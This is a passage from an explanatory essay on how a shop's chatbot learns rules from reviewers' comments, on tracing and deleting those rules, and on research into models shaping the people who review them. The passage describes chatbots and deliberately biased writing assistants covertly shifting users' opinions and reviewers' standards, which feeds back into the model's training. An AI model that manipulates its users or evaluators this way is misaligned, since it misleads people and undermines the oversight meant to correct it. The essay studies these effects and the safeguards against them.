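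Selective use also accounts for much of the gain. The researchers let agents use advice that the same expert had written for ACE and another system, but only after a matching failure. This produced gains of 4.6 and 5.0 points, compared with 8.2 for *SynAct*'s own rules. Those rules repaired 18% of the failures they were applied to, while the other systems' advice repaired 11%. Choosing decisions carefully contributed little, since choosing them at random worked about as well after one round.

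The quality of the correction also matters. With a weaker expert, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average gain on tasks where the rule was used fell from 8.8 to 4.9 points. In one case Sonnet recommended an error that the evidence showed should be avoided. This did no harm, because no failure matched the mistake Sonnet had described. Outside information also seems to help, since access to correct answers turned ACE's loss on FiNER into a gain. On a second financial test, however, ACE did slightly better without the answers (78.5% against 76.5%).

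The tasks could still explain part of the difference. *SynAct* used different benchmarks and models from Wang and colleagues, so the results can't be compared directly. A fair test would use the same tasks and separately vary who writes the rules (an expert or the agent) and when the agent sees them (always or only after a failure). For now, the evidence suggests that using rules selectively protects against losses, and that good outside correction can bring further gains.

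### From agents' records to people's comments

Context collapse should affect rules extracted from human explanations in almost the same way as rules extracted from agents' logs. A model that compresses a long list of rules can drop the gift-card exception whether the rule came from a reviewer or an agent's log. Editing rules individually is therefore a sensible precaution for any rule store.

Error reproduction applies less directly here, because a reviewer can object to a bad answer, while a record only shows what happened. If a wrong rule makes the chatbot add something annoying, reviewers will probably complain and the shop will find the rule, but reviewers may not notice if the rule makes the chatbot leave something out. A reviewer comparing two answers that both omit the gift-card delay will probably write about something else. Reviewers may also get used to the chatbot's style and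 start judging answers by it.

A shop would find it harder to apply rules after a failure, as *SynAct* does. The benchmarks automatically detect when the agent has failed, but nobody can flag the chatbot's bad answer before the customer reads it. During review, the shop could have the chatbot redo only the answers that reviewers reject and check that the rule repairs them. For live answers, the shop would have to decide from the customer's question alone whether the rule applies.

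*SynAct*'s way of collecting corrections may suit people better. The expert answers once per round, and in one example the material for all 49 decisions was about 27,000 characters, which a person could read in less than an hour.

### What remains after a rule is deleted

Deleting a rule removes one entry from the store. Wang and colleagues point out that any later rules a model derived from it remain, and so do the records of what the agent did while following it. A shop that wants to undo a rule has to find those rules and records too.

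Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tried to measure what remains. An agent began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories while it dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A judge model scored how decisive the answers were:

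| Description and memories | Decisiveness |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| Decisive description, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

After the instruction was deleted, 3.4 points (68%) of the five-point shift remained. The experiment used one small model and five questions. The memories also recorded that users liked fast, confident answers, so an agent that read them had a good reason to stay decisive. The result shows that deleting an instruction has limited effect if the evidence for it remains in memory. This is a narrower finding than an error persisting after it has been corrected.

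A second test, with two other models, used embeddings to measure how far the answers moved from the originals. After Tallam restored the description, the distance was still on average 78% to 80% of its earlier value. But the memories in this test were 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared in advance, so the decisive description couldn't have shaped them. Adding any block of short technical text to a prompt might change a model's answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the test can't separate this from a lasting effect of the old description.

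The shop should therefore record where each rule came from by keeping the reviewer's original words, the response they commented on, and the rules that were active when the chatbot wrote that response. If a model extracted the rule from saved conversations, the shop should list those conversations. This record includes more than TellOnce's exact quotations or the cornerstone cases of ripple-down rules, because it also covers the influence of earlier rules.

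With this information, the shop can find every conversation in which the chatbot had the mistaken rule in its prompt, and every later rule that a model drew from those conversations. It can leave those conversations out of future extraction and have a reviewer check the later rules. Some of those rules will be fine, because a rule in the prompt doesn't always affect the answer.

The same links show how much independent support a rule has. Three entries favouring date-only answers are weak evidence if they all come from one misread comment. An editor can also use the original words to repair a bad rewrite. If a model shortens "Give the refund date first, then the exception" to "give the refund date", the editor can find what is missing by reading the original comment, but not by editing the short version.

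None of these experiments measured how much such records help people repair a rule store. Keeping original comments and conversations also means keeping personal information, which a customer may ask the shop to erase. Zhang and colleagues suggest that itemised guidance would make it easier to remove particular knowledge for legal or privacy reasons. The shop could do this only if it knew which items came from that customer's conversation.

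## Can a model shape the explanations it later learns from?

The shop can trace a bad rule through its records, but those records don't show how the chatbot influences the people who review it. The shop's reviewers dislike disclaimers, but suppose a new version of the chatbot adds "processing times may vary" to many refund answers. After a few hundred, an answer without a disclaimer starts to look careless to the reviewers, and one writes, "B is better because it manages expectations." A model extracts a principle from that comment, the shop retrains the chatbot on it, and next month's reviewers see even more disclaimers.

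A chatbot's influence on reviewers can be useful. A new reviewer may learn from the chatbot that refunds to gift cards take longer, then start asking for that fact in other answers. The fact is true whatever the chatbot says, and the reviewer can check it in the payment records. The disclaimer comment contains no such fact about customers. If the shop treats that comment as new evidence that people want disclaimers, it is counting the chatbot's influence as a person's opinion. This is similar to an error returning through stored rules, except that here the error passes through someone's judgment.

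### Counting the same opinion twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) work out when this kind of double counting leads a whole group to a wrong answer. In their mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ people estimate the same unknown number. Each round, everyone takes a noisy measurement. The AI combines people's current estimates and announces the result, and people combine that with their own measurements. More confident estimates count for more.

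Two trust levels control the exchange. The AI multiplies each person's confidence by $a$, and each person multiplies the AI's confidence by $b$. A trust level of 1 means accepting the other's confidence in full, and 0 means ignoring it.

People treat the AI's estimate as independent, although it already contains their own. If each person starts with one unit of confidence, the AI adds up $(N-1)a$ units and each person gets back $(N-1)ab$. They add this to what they already believed and pass the total to the AI again. The group locks in a false belief when

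$$(N-1)\,a\,b > 1$$

With 101 agents, there are 100 people. If both trust levels are 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, so one unit of confidence comes back as 0.81 after one trip and 0.12 after ten. New measurements outweigh this shrinking confidence, and the group reaches the right answer. If both trust levels are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the unit grows to 6.7 after ten trips. New measurements then can't outweigh the growing confidence from the earliest ones, so the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

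"Wrong" here means only that the group never reaches the exact value. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, and because the final estimate draws on many early measurements, it could be quite close. The estimate would be worse if the early measurements shared an error, but they are independent in this model.

The threshold also depends on the AI adding up people's confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, $a$ would be 1/100 and the product would equal $b$, so a false belief would lock in only if people trusted the AI's estimate more than their own. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. A poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends. It's unclear whether training on thousands of comments is more like adding or averaging.

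The most important assumption for the shop is that nobody corrects for the double counting. Reviewers could give less weight to the chatbot's habits if they knew where those habits came from, and the shop could give less weight to comments that repeat them. Qiu and colleagues also leave out fact-checking and what an AI learns from sources other than people, and both would pull a group back toward the truth.

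### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, after which the simulated people updated their views. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, they began in two opposed camps and were tightly bunched after 200 rounds.

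Qiu and colleagues used simulated people instead of real ones, and language models are poor at simulating how people change their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 391 people who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models chose neutral positions too often and changed their views more often than people did, but by less. They also failed to identify the comments that people found convincing. Pohl and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable unless they start from realistic opinions. Qiu and colleagues did take starting opinions from Reddit, which helps, but their results still depend on the simulated people changing their minds as real people would.

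For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under general ones. They then measured diversity as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the tree, $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest cluster containing two concepts drawn at random from the messages, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if the smallest shared cluster always has 100 concepts, the ratio is 100 and $D$ is 0.5. If the smallest shared cluster is always the whole tree, $D$ is 1.

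The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Diversity across all concepts fell with both models, but when the researchers removed messages that looked automated, it rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users and fall among heavy ones. Light users may have been discovering new things to do with ChatGPT, and those who found it unhelpful may have stopped using it.

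The stronger evidence comes from three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downward each time, as expected if newer versions had absorbed more of what users already said. Qiu and colleagues also followed heavy users individually. All six versions of that analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure what caused the drops.

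A narrower range of concepts also doesn't mean people's beliefs are converging. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention much the same concepts. If a new version is especially good at one kind of task, its users' messages may become more alike without anyone changing their mind.

### Settling on the wrong answer

If the shop keeps retraining its chatbot, the changes may get smaller and eventually stop, even if the chatbot hasn't learned what reviewers want. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory that explains how this can happen. A prediction is performative if it changes the thing it predicts, as when a chatbot trained to match reviewers' preferences alters those preferences.

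Suppose the chatbot learns one number, $\theta$, the share of refund questions for which reviewers want a disclaimer, and then adds disclaimers to that share of its answers. Reviewers who have never seen the chatbot use disclaimers want them 20% of the time. Each disclaimer they see makes them expect more, so the share they ask for is

$$p(\theta) = 0.2 + 0.5\,\theta$$

The chatbot starts with no disclaimers and learns to include them in 20% of answers. Reviewers who see those answers want 30%, and with further retraining the share they want rises to 35%, then 37.5%, and settles at 40%. At 40%, which the theory calls a stable point, reviewers want what they already get, so retraining changes nothing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a stable model shapes the data so that its own predictions look optimal in hindsight. The shop would see a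 chatbot that matches its reviewers' preferences perfectly, with no sign that the chatbot had doubled the share of disclaimers they want.

A stable point may not give the best predictions. If the shop measures the average squared error between $\theta$ and each reviewer's wish (1 for a disclaimer, 0 for none), the error is 0.24 at the stable point. It would be only 0.20 if the chatbot never used disclaimers, because reviewers would then agree more and be easier to predict. So 40% is stable, 0% gives the smallest error, and 20% is what people wanted before the chatbot influenced them. The shop has to choose which of these to aim for, because the data alone don't determine which is right.

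Repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle under a condition that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$, 0.5 in the example, is how much the data shifts when the model changes. $\gamma$ is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data or the model can alter the slope of the error. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so retraining settles if $\varepsilon$ is below 1. If reviewers asked for one more point of disclaimers for every point they saw, $\varepsilon$ would be 1, and the share would climb by 20 points at each retraining until every answer had a disclaimer.

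The theorem requires an error curve with a single, clearly curved valley. Large neural networks don't have one, so it doesn't guarantee that a retrained chatbot will settle at all. The theory is more useful as a warning about the shop's tests, because agreement between a chatbot and its daily users doesn't show whether the chatbot learned their preferences or taught them new ones.

### How far a model's answers move people

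Both theories depend on how strongly people respond to a model. The closest thing to a test of the full loop is an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers answered "sad" 65% of the time.

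The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the data contains few reliable clues, a classifier predicts better if it consistently favors the more common answer. When trained on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. When the researchers instead gave it correct labels and switched only enough to create the same 3-point bias, it didn't exaggerate the bias. People's reasons are also inconsistent, so a model that learns from written explanations may exaggerate a slight tendency in them too.

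New participants then judged arrays. After each judgment, they saw another answer and could change their own. The table shows how often their initial answers were "sad" in the first and last of six blocks.

| Whose answers they saw | Whose they were told they were | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's | An AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Classifier's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
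| People's | An AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People's | A person's | No significant change | No significant change |

Both the classifier's stronger bias and the label "AI" therefore had an effect. Each group had 50 people. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second classifier on the answers of people influenced by the first, so the experiment covers one pass through the loop, not the repeated retraining that the theories describe.

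Working with an accurate AI also improved people's judgment. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated made them overestimate too. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large. A shop therefore can't find the affected comments by asking reviewers whether the chatbot has influenced them.

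Experiments on writing come closer to explaining a preference than experiments on judging faces do, because participants have to put an opinion into words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

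A team including several of the same researchers has since repeated and extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people in total (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases in favour of the tests. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less, so the effect didn't come only from learning new arguments.

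The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks beforehand and covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved toward its side, while those of people who wrote alone didn't. Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

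*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, found that people accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant had determined which ideas they considered. Similarly, a reviewer may sincerely agree that an answer "manages expectations" even though they would never have thought of that standard without the chatbot.

The researchers deliberately biased all these assistants and measured only short-term effects. An ordinary chatbot would probably have a weaker and less consistent influence on any one opinion, but reviewers may work with it for months. No one has measured how their explanations change over that time.

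### Explanations written with a model's help

A reviewer can also have a chatbot write the explanation. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how often online workers do something like this. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their work on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. The workers used ChatGPT on 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable rise over that time. But 68% of them used it at least once, and the 5% who used it on the most submissions accounted for 64% of the assisted ones.

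Other estimates are much higher. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in summer 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older website for paid online tasks. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text online said they had seen model-written answers in it.

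These figures are compatible. Sehgal and colleagues counted every kind of task, including those that only need a few clicks, and people may use ChatGPT more when they have to write. Their figure could also be too low because they saw only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and recruited only about 50 people for each version of their survey. None of these studies specifically examined people who explain preferences between model responses, so the rate for that work is unknown.

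A low average can hide a serious problem in a small project. If one of a shop's ten reviewers has a chatbot write every comment, a tenth of the explanations come from a model, and they will probably repeat the same few themes. Of the assisted submissions Sehgal and colleagues found, 55% involved subjective answers such as attitudes and preferences. The risk of rejection wouldn't have deterred anyone, since researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was recorded.

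Some projects openly give annotators a model's suggestions to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect with 410 annotators. Most labelled the themes in 200 quotations from community conversations about Covid vaccines, with five people for each quotation. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

A majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without seeing its suggestions, but 81% to 87% when the suggestions were on screen, depending on the display format. The theme "Basing decisions on data" went from the rarest reason for getting vaccinated, with 4 cases, to one of the more common, with 19. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

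People seem to have largely followed whichever model's suggestions they saw, rather than just using them to notice themes they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues tested suggestions from both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. When they scored each model against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, both reached an F1 of 0.79, up from 0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama. The two models' labels matched each other less well, at 0.62. A developer who used these people's labels as the correct answers would conclude that either model was good at the task.

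### Which safeguards work?

Warnings are the simplest safeguard, but they have worked poorly. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Schroeder and colleagues found that labeling suggestions as coming from an AI made little difference to how often people followed them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that side with the user.

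Asking people not to outsource their comments to AI may work better. Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, but answer quality fell. Because a few workers account for most AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking each worker's record across many tasks as well as individual answers. For a shop, that would mean reading a sample of each reviewer's comments side by side.

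Collecting people's reasons before they see a model's output keeps that output from influencing those reasons, but earlier outputs still can. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people check an AI's answers, recorded each participant's first impression before revealing the answer. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, however, people always judged the faces before seeing the AI's answer, and their bias still grew from block to block.

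Reviewers of a chatbot also have to see its responses to compare them. The shop could first ask them what a good answer to the customer's question would contain, then show them the responses. The poster experiment gives some reason for caution, since stating reasons first changed what people chose. And a reviewer who has read a thousand of the chatbot's answers may describe the ideal answer in the chatbot's style.

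It is therefore important to have some reviewers who haven't seen the chatbot. Glickman and Sharot, and Schroeder and colleagues, could measure a model's influence only because some people in their studies worked without it. The shop could randomly assign new reviewers to judge answers written by its staff, then have them and the regular reviewers judge the same new set of responses. In the disclaimer example, the new reviewers would want disclaimers 20% of the time and the regular ones 40%, revealing an influence that wasn't visible at the stable point. Researchers have used such groups in single experiments, but none of these studies kept one through repeated retraining.

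A gap between the groups could still reflect useful learning. Regular reviewers may ask for the gift-card exception more often because they know about it. To check, the shop could give both groups the payment records and see whether the gap closes. It would be hard to find new reviewers who have never used any chatbot. Of the 2,500 Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed, about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Comparing the groups can therefore reveal the influence of the shop's own chatbot, but not the influence of patterns that most chatbots share.

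The shop could also track how varied its reviewers' explanations are, for example by counting the themes in a fixed number of comments each month. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that a change would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't show what was wrong, since diversity moved in different directions for different models and measures. Diversity may fall because everyone has learned the same true fact, or rise because the shop has hired new people. It could stay level while all the reviewers drift in the same direction. Keeping people in the exchange may preserve some variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AIs that revised each other's stories lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AIs kept a better balance. No study here has tested whether acting on a fall in diversity prevents lock-in.

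Asking reviewers to confirm extracted rules helps catch misreadings but does little to guard against influence. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators could reject any suggestion, and a majority accepted most of them. A reviewer who has come to expect disclaimers will also sincerely confirm a rule that requires them. The shop could make confirmation more informative by showing half the reviewers the extracted rule and the other half its opposite. If most people in both groups agreed with what they saw, their approval would be little evidence for either rule. The shop should also include reviewers who haven't used the chatbot, because people who share its habits could accept the rule, reject its opposite, and still be repeating what they learned from it.
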